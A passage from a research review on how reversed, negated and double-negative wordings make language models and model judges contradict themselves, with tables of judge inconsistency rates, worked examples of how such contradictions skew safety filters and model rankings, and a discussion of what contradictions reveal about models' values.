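Reasoning can also reduce the average pull without reducing it much in close cases. With reasoning, Haiku 4.5's susceptibility m fell by 59 percent, but s fell by a similar proportion, so the ratio m/s hardly changed. In the formula, the pull at an exact tie depends only on that ratio. By this estimate, Haiku 4.5 with reasoning contradicts itself on a narrower range of dilemmas, but wording still affects its answers to evenly balanced ones about as much as before. The estimate is rough because many of its answers with reasoning were close to 0 or 100 percent.

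Some of the apparent effect of reasoning is a change in stance. At the high reasoning setting, the average graded stance of all three GPT models moved 0.10 to 0.19 points toward the action with better consequences, while the Claude models' average stance barely changed. An evaluator who compares yes/no answers with and without reasoning would conflate these changes in stance with the reduced pull toward an answer.

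The name of a setting also doesn't reliably indicate how much a model reasoned. Sonnet 5 at its low setting used no reasoning tokens in 99 percent of requests, and Sonnet 4.6 with a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens typically used only seven of them. The small differences between these configurations and the ones without reasoning are therefore almost no evidence of what reasoning does.

### Assumptions and precision

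Huang's calculation of b assumes that "approve" and "oppose" are complements, but a model might answer "no" to both because it holds neither position, as many people do with "forbid" and "allow". The letter and digit labels partly test this, because such a model should also pick whichever label means "no", which would make its verdict attachment negative. Sonnet 4.5's verdict attachment was +0.04 with A and B, although only eleven dilemmas had complete data, and −0.13 with the digits, which covered all eighteen. Holding neither position could therefore explain a small part of its word pull of −0.70, but not most of it.

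Indifference is an even weaker explanation. Nearly all of the dilemmas were close to a tie for both models, yet Sonnet 4.5 had a word pull of −0.70 and GPT-5.4-mini had one of +0.01. If a near-tie alone made a model say "no" to both questions, GPT-5.4-mini should have done so too.

Each configuration gave many answers, but they cover at most eighteen dilemmas, and a different selection of dilemmas could shift the averages. Huang's 95 percent intervals allow for this, but in a simulation they contained the true value only about 90 percent of the time on average, and much less often in the worst cases. Huang also did not adjust them for the number of comparisons. Of 276 published estimates, 139 had intervals that excluded zero, whereas chance alone would produce about 14. There is no doubt that these pulls exist or that the largest ones are real, but an individual estimate of 0.05 could easily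 be noise.

The rules for reading answers can also affect the results. Sonnet 4.6 at its maximum setting often put its answer in bold or italics with a full stop inside the formatting. The main analysis discarded 2,399 such replies out of 6,912 requests. Including them changes the model's word pull from −0.16 to −0.11. These replies were more common when the model's view was close to a tie, which is where the wording matters most.

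A model's pulls can also change over time under the same model name. Over seven weeks in 2026, a measure of Sonnet 4.6's position pull shrank by about half, from −0.18 to −0.09, while the contrast between "approve" and "oppose" stayed at −0.27. The comparison used only eleven matched groups of answers, so the size of the change is uncertain. Huang recommends repeating some questions before combining data from different dates, and reporting any change alongside the combined result.

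## Reversed questions put to model judges

Model judges give short answers like the ones Huang studied, but many of the questions they judge have a correct answer. Hwang and colleagues tested fourteen judges on four such tasks: deciding whether an answer was truthful, whether a response gave concrete help toward a prohibited goal (jailbreak detection), whether a text was toxic, and whether a sentence was grammatical. The jailbreak task had 300 items and the others had 1,000 each. For every item, each judge answered both the original question and its opposite, writing a one-sentence reason before each "yes" or "no".

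### A property and its negation

A judge contradicts itself when it gives the same answer to a question and its reverse. The table shows the percentage of items on which this happened for nine of the judges. The last column shows each judge's lean toward "yes", in percentage points.

| Judge | Truthfulness | Jailbreak | Toxicity | Grammar | Average | Lean toward "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
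| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 59.4 | 80.1 | 34.2 | 91.6 | 66.3 | +0.2 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 23.7 | 41.1 | 7.4 | 22.6 | 23.7 | +2.2 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 7.9 | +2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7 | 63.0 | 44.9 | 45.4 | 59.5 | −18.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8 | 12.7 | 70.9 | 4.3 | 26.4 | −3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3 | 11.0 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 7.0 | +2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 10.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 7.6 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 5.7 | −0.8 |
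| GPT-5 | 5.6 | 10.7 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 5.8 | −1.4 |

Average inconsistency ranged from 5.69 percent for GPT-5-mini to 66.29 percent for LLaMA 3.2 1B. A judge answering at random would be inconsistent half the time, so a rate well above 50 percent means the judge tends to repeat its answer when the question is reversed. LLaMA 3.2 1B did this for 92 percent of the sentences in the grammar task.

Eight judges had average contradiction rates below 10 percent. These were the four from OpenAI and the four open-weight models with at least 32 billion parameters. But larger models were not always more consistent. Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 71 percent of the toxicity items, compared with 6 percent for the version half its size, and Hwang and colleagues don't explain why. The newest judge, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, so these results don't include the strongest current models.

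Across all fourteen judges, the jailbreak and truthfulness tasks produced the most contradictions, at about 25 percent each, compared with 18 percent for toxicity and 17 percent for grammar. These averages mostly reflect the weakest judges. Among the eight more consistent judges, the rates were about 9 percent for jailbreaks and truthfulness, 6 percent for grammar and 4 percent for toxicity.

The jailbreak questions contrast "provide" with "avoid", which are not strict opposites, so some of these contradictions may come from the wording. If "avoid" demanded more of a response than "not provide", a judge could reasonably answer "no" to both questions about a borderline case, but should never answer "yes" to both. GPT-5 did both. It said that a response about a video game glorifying violence against civilians both provided concrete guidance and avoided it, citing specific design elements for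 the first answer and calling the description high-level for the second. For a response about stealing from a charity, GPT-5 answered "no" twice, calling the text too vague the first time and specific the second.

Chance variation explains little of GPT-5-mini's inconsistency. When Hwang and colleagues ran identical prompts three times, its answers disagreed on 0.8 percent of items, compared with 5.69 percent for reversed questions. They did not repeat identical prompts for the other thirteen judges, and a rate measured on one model and task can't be applied to another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini changed their verdicts on identical pairwise comparisons 13 to 14 percent of the time on average. The judges Hwang and colleagues tested probably varied less, because the randomness setting was zero wherever a model allowed it.

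### Leaning toward "yes" or "no"

The score in the last column is the share of "yes" answers across both questions, minus 50 percentage points. A judge that answers "yes" and "no" equally often scores zero, regardless of how the other judges answered. Hwang and colleagues describe the score as centred on the mean, but their formula subtracts one half, and the fourteen scores don't average zero.

A judge that never contradicts itself scores zero. As with acquiescence in surveys, only the two kinds of contradiction affect the score:

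lean = (share answering "yes" twice − share answering "no" twice) / 2

A judge can also score zero by making both kinds of contradiction equally often. LLaMA 3.2 1B, the least consistent judge, has a lean of only +0.2 because it answered "yes" twice on roughly a third of the items and "no" twice on another third. GPT-5's lean of −1.4 is small because it contradicted itself on only 4.7 percent of all 3,300 items. Together, these figures imply that it answered "no" twice on 3.7 percent of items and "yes" twice on 1.0 percent, so nearly four in five of its contradictions were double "no" answers.

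All four OpenAI judges leaned toward "no" and all four LLaMA judges toward "yes", although LLaMA 3.2 1B's lean is too small to distinguish from zero. The Qwen models were split. After subtracting each judge's overall lean, Hwang and colleagues found that the grammar and toxicity tasks drew more "yes" answers, and the jailbreak and truthfulness tasks more "no" answers. Each task had only one pair of prompts, so this pattern could come from the prompts' wording. The prompts always printed "Yes" before "No", so the score combines word pull, position pull and verdict attachment.

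*Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* reports a related bias, in which several models judged value statements and the sentiment of texts more negatively when they had to choose between two answers than when they used a continuous scale. That comparison doesn't reverse the question, so it can't show whether the models favored the word "no" or judged the content more harshly.

### Which response is worse?

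For pairwise judges, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, defined negation invariance. Let F(xᵢ, xⱼ) be the judge's verdict on the original question when item xᵢ comes first and xⱼ second, and let G(xᵢ, xⱼ) be its verdict on the reversed question with the items in the same order. For N items, the score is

s_neg = 1/(N(N − 1)) × Σ 1[G(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ¬F(xᵢ, xⱼ)]

The sum covers every ordered pair of different items. The symbol ¬ reverses a verdict, and 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For example, three summaries, P, Q and R, make six ordered pairs. The answers below are invented.

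| Printed order | Which is more coherent? | Which is less coherent? | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q | P | Q | Yes |
| Q, P | P | P | No |
| P, R | P | R | Yes |
| R, P | R | P | Yes |
| Q, R | Q | R | Yes |
| R, Q | Q | Q | No |

The judge reverses its verdict in four of six rows, so its negation invariance is 67 percent. A judge that guessed would average 50 percent, and one that always named the same summary for both questions would score 0.

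Passing the negation test is separate from being invariant to printed order. When P and R swap places, the judge's answer about which is more coherent changes, yet it passes the negation test in both orders. With Q and P, the judge names P as more coherent in both orders but fails the negation test in one of them. A low negation score can come from position bias as well as from a tendency to name a particular summary whichever question is asked, because a judge that always picks the first summary also gives the same answer to both questions. Comparing results across the two printed orders distinguishes these causes.

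A judge is transitive if, whenever it prefers P to Q and Q to R, it also prefers P to R. Testing this requires at least three items but no reversed question. The first, third and fifth rows of the example satisfy transitivity, but in the other three the judge prefers P to Q, Q to R and R to P.

Liu and colleagues tested ten models from 2023 and 2024, and their results are now mainly of historical interest. When the models compared summaries for coherence, negation invariance ranged from 48.9 percent for Llama-3-8B to 84.9 percent for DeepSeek-V2. On the original question, Llama-3-8B agreed with human judgments 67.8 percent of the time and kept its verdict in 76.1 percent of pairs when the summaries swapped places, so it was not guessing. It probably struggled with the reversed question. Training on reversed comparisons later raised the score of a Llama-3-8B judge considerably.

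Asking the judges to reason in writing did not reliably help. Across the thirty combinations of model and task that Liu and colleagues tested, covering three tasks, written reasoning raised negation invariance in fourteen and lowered it in sixteen. Llama-2-13B fell from 84.0 to 40.3 percent on summaries, while Phi-3-mini rose from 39.4 to 80.5 percent on the relevance of documents. Newer judges may benefit more, because *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that removing written reasoning made judges generally less consistent, but that experiment did not reverse the question.

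With longer lists of options, a judge can partially contradict itself. Ahn and Yin compared the answers a model named as correct with those it didn't name as incorrect. Their score is 100 minus the overlap between the two lists, measured by F1. In the earlier example, GPT-4 named C as correct and C, D and E as incorrect, which left A and B. The lists [C] and [A, B] don't overlap, so the score is 100. If GPT-4 had named A, B and D as incorrect, leaving [C, E], the score would have been 33.

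Average inconsistency scores ranged from 39.98 for GPT-4 to 79.55 for Llama 3, and varied by less than one point over five repetitions. Partial mismatches count toward the score, so GPT-4's 40 doesn't mean that it contradicted itself on 40 percent of questions. Llama 3 often failed to give a valid answer, which also counts as inconsistency. Reminding GPT-4 that the incorrect options are those that differ from the correct ones lowered its score on mathematics problems, which suggests that the negation was part of the difficulty.

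Few researchers have asked current judges which of two responses is worse. Song and colleagues' prompts include that question, but all five pairwise prompts in *JudgeSense* ask for the better or stronger response.

### "More" and "less"

Arithmetic problems can show whether a comparative word makes a model wrong as well as inconsistent. *More or Less Wrong* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) used 300 problems that each describe amounts for two people, such as the money each spent. The model had to say whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first person's. Some prompts were neutral. Others included "more", "less" or "equal", either in a direct question or in a remark, for example that a person often spends more.

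For each possible answer, Shafiei and colleagues measured how often a model gave it on problems where it was wrong. With a neutral prompt, the six models answered "more" on 26 to 93 percent of the problems where that was wrong. Adding "more" or "less" to the prompt generally made models wrongly give that answer more often, and adding "equal" raised the rate of wrong "equal" answers from almost zero to as high as 94 percent.

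Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception to this pattern. A remark containing "less" at the start of the prompt raised its wrong "more" answers from 26 to 51 percent, while a direct question containing "more" lowered them to 20 percent. Some of these errors may occur because models swap the subject and referent. Shafiei and colleagues noticed that models often did the sum correctly but described the wrong person. For example, a model might say that Person A spends less when the expected answer was that Person B spends more. Both statements are true, but the scoring counts the first as an error.

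Reasoning in free text brought most error rates below 30 percent, while reasoning in a fixed data format helped less. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a second model extracted the final answer from the free text and could have corrected some of the swaps.

In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang make a similar change to fairness tests, contrasting "A is better than B" with "B is worse than A". They conclude that differences in wording help explain why a model can look fair in a standard test and still give biased responses elsewhere. They study the model being tested, but a judge that compares responses also has to handle both wordings.

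### Criteria that describe faults

Evaluators often give a judge a *rubric*, a list of criteria each worth some number of points. HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with criteria written by clinicians, includes criteria that describe faults and carry negative points. The judge has to mark such a criterion as "met" when the response has the fault.

The standard instructions warn judges about this. *RubricHub* (2026) reproduces an example in which an assistant correctly says that smoking is bad for you, and the criterion is "fails to give the user ...". The right verdict is "not met" because the information was accurate. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of how errors in rewards affect training, uses the same instructions for its main judge.

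A judge that takes "met" to mean "good" can give a good response and a bad one the same score. Suppose a rubric adds 5 points for accurate advice and subtracts 5 for dangerous advice. An accurate, safe response should score 5, and an inaccurate, dangerous one should score −5. If the judge marks the dangerous-advice criterion "met" for the safe response and "not met" for the dangerous one, both score 0.

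Other papers use further safeguards. *LexRubric* (2026), a set of legal tasks, gives judges a long explanation of negative criteria and tells them whether each criterion is negative. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a separate prompt for faults, which asks whether the fault is "PRESENT" or "NOT_PRESENT". These labels are less likely to confuse a judge, since "present" doesn't sound like praise.

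Few studies directly test current judges on such criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but every criterion had positive points. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) examined the internal activity of two judges and found more features that identified flaws than ones that identified merits. The judges had instructions to assign penalties, and the paper leaves open whether positive wording would change the result.

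Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed HealthBench criteria, but used an old, small judge, Qwen2.5-7B. Another small model rewrote one criterion for each of 1,000 conversations to mean the opposite, while the response stayed the same. The judge reversed its verdict for only 16.8 percent of Gemma's responses and 32.2 percent of LLaMA's.

These rates probably exaggerate the effect of polarity. In nearly all the failures, the judge marked the response as violating both versions. This happened in 82.4 percent of all pairs for Gemma and 64.7 percent for LLaMA. That can be correct if the two criteria are not strict opposites. For example, a response that names no drug fails both "names the correct dose" and "names an incorrect dose". Bagaria and colleagues checked the rewritten criteria by hand but don't report how many were strict opposites.

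The judge was also unreliable when the criterion wasn't reversed. In another test, it graded one response written to satisfy a criterion and one written to violate it. It gave the expected pair of verdicts in only 37.7 percent of cases and got both wrong in 17.8 percent, so it would often contradict itself under any wording.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, tested newer judges with a different kind of change, which should not affect the verdict. They wrote twelve rules for counsellors, each both as a plain requirement and as a double negative. For example, one rule was that the counsellor asks a question before giving advice, and its double negative was that the counsellor does not give advice without having asked one. Six inexpensive models changed their verdicts between the two versions in 12.1 percent of cases with English rules and 14.1 percent with Korean ones.

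The rate varied widely between models. On short, specially written dialogues, and with a second pair of equivalent wordings included, it ranged from 2.8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 10.1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 with English rules. With Korean rules, it ranged from 3.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 24.3 percent for GPT-5.4 nano. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model that reasoned before answering, never changed its verdict between the plain and double-negative versions in English but changed it in 3.5 percent of cases in Korean. However, nearly a tenth of its verdicts in the whole study were missing, mostly because its replies exceeded the length limit.

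A correct reason didn't guarantee a correct verdict. One Korean rule was that the counsellor does not finish the last turn without summarising the conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked it as violated, giving the reason that the counsellor had summarised.

Some of the changes that Han and Kim counted may be harmless, because judges could also answer "not applicable". If a counsellor gives no advice, one judge might call the rule about asking before giving advice "met" and another "not applicable", and few scoring systems would penalise either. Claude drafted all the rules, and no person reviewed them before the experiment, so some of the supposedly equivalent rules may differ in meaning.

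Models that judge images have similar trouble. *NegT2IBench* (2026) asked about each required element of a picture in affirmative and negated form. Qwen3-VL-32B reversed its answer for 77.5 percent of the elements. The older, smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so for 40.7 percent, so it usually gave the same answer to both forms. Every judge also agreed less with the correct labels when the prompts used negation.

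### What a 6 percent contradiction rate can do

When two questions are strict complements, exactly one answer in each contradictory pair is wrong. A judge that contradicts itself on 6 percent of items therefore has an average error rate of at least 3 percent across the two wordings. The true rate can be higher, because a judge can also be consistently wrong. All of the errors may fall under one wording, so the judge's accuracy can depend heavily on which question is used.

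Suppose a safety filter checks 100,000 responses, of which 1,000 are harmful and the rest harmless. The judge contradicts itself on 6 percent of each group and is right about all the others. An operator can ask "Is this harmful?" and block every "yes", or ask "Is this harmless?" and block every "no". The second row of the table uses roughly GPT-5's mix of contradictions.

| Contradictions | Question | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses blocked |
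|---|---|---|---|
| All "no" twice | Harmful? | 60 | 0 |
| | Harmless? | 0 | 5,940 |
| Four in five "no" twice | Harmful? | 48 | 1,188 |
| | Harmless? | 12 | 4,752 |
| Half "no" twice, half "yes" twice | Harmful? | 30 | 2,970 |
| | Harmless? | 30 | 2,970 |

If every contradiction is a "no" to both questions, a judge asked whether each response is harmless blocks all 1,000 harmful ones, but about 86 percent of the responses it blocks are harmless. Asked whether each response is harmful, it avoids those false alarms but lets 60 harmful responses through. If the contradictions are split evenly between "no" to both questions and "yes" to both, the totals are the same under either question, so an operator who compared only the totals would not notice that the judge had changed its verdict on 6,000 responses.

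False alarms would probably be fewer in ordinary use. The jailbreak items all concern prohibited goals, whereas most of what a chatbot writes is clearly allowed. If contradictions cluster in close cases, as they did in Huang's dilemmas, ordinary text such as a soup recipe should seldom produce one.

Reversing the question can also change which of two models ranks higher. Suppose a judge compares replies from models X and Y 1,000 times, and each time is asked both which reply is better and which is worse. Its answers are consistent in 940 comparisons, and each model wins 470 of these. In the other 60, it picks the same reply as both better and worse, choosing X's reply 40 times and Y's 20 times. X therefore wins by 510 to 490 when the question is "which is better?" When the question is "which is worse?", the reply the judge picks loses, so Y wins by 510 to 490.

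With 1,000 comparisons, a lead of 20 is well within sampling error, and a careful evaluator would call it a tie. Collecting more comparisons reduces the sampling error but not the naming tendency. With 100,000 comparisons and the same proportions, the two questions would give leads that looked conclusive but pointed in opposite directions. Randomising the printed order would cancel a pull toward the first reply, but not a tendency to name the more distinctive reply. People showed that kind of tendency when they called Reagan both more confident and more insecure.

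*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that cause most of a judge's inconsistency are often the least important for recovering a ranking, because the two responses are close in quality. This is reassuring when the ranked models differ widely. But when two models are nearly equal, close comparisons may be most of the evidence, and a small naming tendency can decide which model ranks first.

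## What contradictory answers show about values

When a model judge contradicts itself about whether a sentence is grammatical, one of its answers is wrong. A moral dilemma has no answer key, so a contradiction there invites a different conclusion, which is that the respondent has no real view. The argument has two premises:

1. A respondent that held a value would answer a reversed pair consistently.
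2. This respondent does not answer consistently.

If both are true, the respondent doesn't hold the value.

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) similarly conclude from a related test that current AI systems seem to lack unified preference structures. Eight models played a game in which they picked 1, 2 or 3 and scored that many points. In most versions, picking 3 also brought a penalty for the model itself, such as less computing power or deletion, with a severity from 0 to 10. A model that cared about the penalty should give up points once the penalty became severe enough. Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario showed a coherent pattern, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off.

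The 26 cases only weakly support this. The prompt also told the model that its goal was to maximise its points, so a model that picked 3 at every severity could have been following instructions. It could also have been consistently indifferent to its own deletion, which would not mean that it had no preferences about anything else.

### Testing the premises

The second premise is harder to establish for people than for models, because each person usually sees only one wording. The total of 128 percent in Shafir and Cheek's first new version of the custody problem shows that the question affected some people's answers, but not that any one person would contradict themselves. Models still need a baseline in which the same wording is repeated, to rule out chance variation.

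The first premise, that a value guarantees consistent answers, holds only if the questions are strict complements, the respondent understands both, and nothing except the value affects the answers. A contradiction shows that one of these conditions failed or that the value is missing, but not which of these is true.

The same argument would be unconvincing if it were about knowledge. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* tested 29 models on simple inferences, such as whether something that is probably true might be true. Each model's score was the lower of its accuracy on questions where "yes" was correct and its accuracy on questions where "no" was correct, so a model that always answered "yes" scored zero. Only nine models beat chance. Accuracy also differed by up to 64 percentage points between questions with the same meaning, depending on whether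 they used a prefix, as in "incorrect", or the word "not". Such a gap doesn't prove that a model lacks the logical rule, since the wording may keep it from applying a rule it applies elsewhere.

A contradiction is weaker evidence that a respondent lacks a value when respondents who hold the value also contradict themselves often. Suppose half of all respondents hold a firm value and the other half guess, contradicting themselves on half of question pairs. If those with a firm value contradict themselves on 5 percent of pairs, a respondent who contradicts themselves on a single pair has a 91 percent chance of being a guesser. If a strong tendency to answer "no" raises the 5 percent rate to 40 percent, that chance is only 56 percent, close to the 50 percent chance before the respondent answered.

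### Five explanations

There are at least five explanations for a contradiction, and they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Contradictions should be most common when | They should become rarer when |
|---|---|---|
| No settled value | the respondent has no basis for an opinion | "no opinion" is an option |
| Stable value, distorted answer | the options are nearly tied | the answer format lacks the favoured word or position |
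| Preference constructed while answering | important considerations conflict | the respondent considers both questions together |
| Information in the wording | other evidence is scarce | the respondent knows the wording was chosen at random |
| Failure to process negation | the respondent is confident of the original answer | neither question contains a negation |

### No settled value

The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their two answers were often only weakly related. Many seemed to have no opinion and to answer out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) calls such answers non-attitudes and argues that preference datasets contain many of them.

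The evidence from Ghafouri and colleagues includes 44 cases in which a person rated the same chatbot reply to the same prompt more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, but they told the two apart mainly by the content of the reply. A greeting gives people little basis for a preference, whereas a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model could seem either balanced or evasive. They therefore assumed an explanation for the inconsistent scores without testing it. Because the 44 cases were selected for inconsistency, they also don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

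Repeating a question is a less useful test for models, because a model can give the same answer every time to one wording without having a view. Rating very different dilemmas almost identically, as Nemotron-3-Nano did when run without reasoning, is a better sign that a model has no view.

### A stable value and a distorted answer

Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides some of the best evidence for this explanation. It had a strong tendency to answer "no" in Huang's experiment, yet its yes/no answers ranked the dilemmas much as its graded ratings did. Contradictions also concentrated near ties, as this explanation predicts.

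Researchers can only identify a distorted answer by comparing it with another measure of the same value, and that measure has a format too. Agreement between several formats is good evidence of a stable value, but when they disagree, researchers cannot tell from the answers alone which format is distorting the value.

### Preferences constructed while answering

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published the classic demonstration of constructed preferences in 1971. Their participants considered pairs of bets, one offering a good chance of a small prize and the other a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Slovic argues that people often have no complete ranking, so they work out a preference when asked, using whatever the question makes prominent. A price is an amount of money, so asking for one draws attention to the size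 of the prize.

Constructing a preference in response to a question differs from having no view, because the considerations behind the answer are real. Someone who wants both a likely win and a large one hasn't decided how to trade them off until a question requires it. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore treat constructed preferences as a weak signal. If a person prefers reply A in 75 percent of contexts, that is useful information as long as the contexts differ in relevant ways, not just in the order the replies are printed.

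Their second dataset contains people's ratings of how harmful various requests are. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a close paraphrase at 0. For requests with equivalent meanings, 16.7 percent of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. This is limited evidence that people were constructing their preferences, because the ratings cover only three pairs of requests and a gap of 100 points could be a slip or a misreading.

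For a language model, the analogous claim is that the prompt determines which of many learned considerations influence the answer. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) asked models about general principles and then gave them concrete choices. The share of answers favouring a principle changed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the principle doesn't settle some of the choices. One question asks whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and one of its scenarios involves killing *two* people to save five. A model can accept the first and reject the second without contradicting itself.

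### Information in the wording

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in 2006 that two logically equivalent descriptions can give a listener different information, because speakers don't choose between them at random. People are more likely to call a glass "half full" if it was empty before, so a listener who hears "half full" can reasonably infer that someone has been filling it.

The same reasoning can justify answering "yes" to both questions in a reversed pair. Suppose half of all replies are rude and half are polite. People ask "Is this rude?" for 60 percent of the rude replies and 30 percent of the polite ones, and ask "Is this polite?" for the rest. A respondent who can't judge the reply directly but knows these habits should give a 67 percent chance that it is rude when asked the first question, and a 64 percent chance that it is polite when asked the second. The two "yes" probabilities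 add up to about 130 percent, even though the respondent used the evidence correctly each time.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* notes that a question beginning "Is it not probable that" can sound as though the asker expects a "yes". Language models may have learned such associations from text written by people who chose their words for a reason. But in an experiment that asks about every item in both wordings, the wording carries no information about the item. An evaluator could test whether these associations explain the contradictory answers by telling the model that a coin toss determined the wording and checking whether the contradictions become rarer.

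This explanation can account for extra "yes" answers if people tend to ask about properties they suspect are present. It is a weaker explanation for Sonnet 4.5's "no" to both approving and opposing, because each wording would have to count as evidence against the position it names.

### Failure to process negation

A respondent with a clear view may also give contradictory answers because it misunderstands one of the questions. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, gave eight models factual, logical and visual questions and then added "not" or a similar expression. A model that answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of Spain should name somewhere else when asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" When models had answered the original question correctly, they changed their answer to the negated one only 28.9 percent (Llama 3.1 8B) to 62.6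 percent (Gemma 3 27B) of the time. The rate was 48.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 60.3 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.

Yoon and colleagues also examined the internal activity of four open models. Negation weakened the components that retrieve the original answer, such as Madrid, and strengthened a favoured alternative of the same kind, such as Paris. If the weakening was too small, the model still answered "Madrid". Psychological research suggests that people instead retrieve the original meaning first and then use it to work out what to exclude.

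The open models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident of it. In Huang's dilemmas, by contrast, models contradicted themselves less often when they held a firm view. Evaluators can therefore distinguish a misread negation from a bias toward one answer by plotting contradictions against the strength of the model's view.

As in surveys, the answer words can also help show why a model contradicts itself. A model that overlooks "not" repeats whichever answer it gave to the original question, while a model biased toward one word favours that word across all questions. Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to both versions of most dilemmas, which fits a bias toward "no". Huang's prompts used "oppose" instead of "not approve", which removed the "not" that a model could overlook.

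The failure rates in this experiment probably don't carry over to ordinary reversed pairs. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is an odd question with many correct answers, and a model might treat "not" as a typo. GPT-5 contradicted itself on only about 6 percent of the items in Hwang and colleagues' experiment. The questions also weren't about values, so although the results show that a misread negation can cause contradictions, they don't show how many contradictions about values it explains.

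### Looking for a single set of values

Evaluators can also ask whether any one set of values could have produced all of a respondent's answers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested this with six models and questions about the prices of flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Each prompt described a user's preferences, and the model estimated what that user would pay, so the results concern the models' estimates of a user's values, not the models' own values.

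The models answered two kinds of question. One asked for the most the user would pay for a single item. The other presented two items with listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. If U(x) and U(y) are the values of the two items and p and q are their listed prices, the answer to the second question should be

r = [U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p]

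Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay up to $400 for flight X and $500 for flight Y, and the listed prices are $300 and $350. The user would gain $100 from buying X and $150 from buying Y, so Y's price could rise by $50 before the user stopped preferring it. If the model directly estimates this increase as $20, the two methods differ by $30, or about 9 percent of the average listed price. If it estimates −$20, the direct estimate implies that the user prefers X, while the calculation implies that the user prefers Y.

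Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and averaged the answers to reduce chance variation. They then gave each item the dollar value that best fitted the averages, without assuming anything about what makes a flight or a room valuable. Their main assumption was that each extra dollar of price makes an offer worth one dollar less. The table shows the typical remaining error (root mean squared error) as a percentage of listed prices. The last column shows in how many of 48 comparisons the answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers.

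| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Opposite preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 2.1% |

For five of the models, statistical tests ruled out a single set of values in each of the nine combinations of user description and item type. For Qwen, they ruled it out in four. But a test with enough data can reject an exact fit even when the error is too small to matter. For flights and apartments, one set of values described the answers to within a few percent of the price, which would be surprising if the models had no stable estimate of what the user wanted.

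The misfit for hotels is much larger, though the design may explain some of the difference. For each user, the flight test had 38 questions and 19 adjustable values, or two questions per value. The hotel test had 23 questions and three adjustable values, so it was harder to fit. Ford and colleagues caution against treating this as a controlled comparison. They also didn't collect human answers, so the experiment can't show whether the models are less consistent than the people whose preferences they estimate.

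### Several rankings instead of one

A respondent that fails a test for having a single set of values may have several sets. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven open models to compare pairs of items, including people whom a runaway car might hit. Suppose a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. If its choices come from a single ranking with random noise, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. GPT-OSS 20B broke this rule by choosing to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Violations remained when the wording and printed order stayed the same.

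Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of rankings often predicted the answers better than a single ranking, as if the model drew one ranking at random for each request. For the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.6 for the pooled answers of many people. But the effective number was also 4.9 for OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two cities had more people. Cities have only one correct ranking by population, so needing several rankings to describe a model's answers doesn't by itself show that the model has several sets of values.

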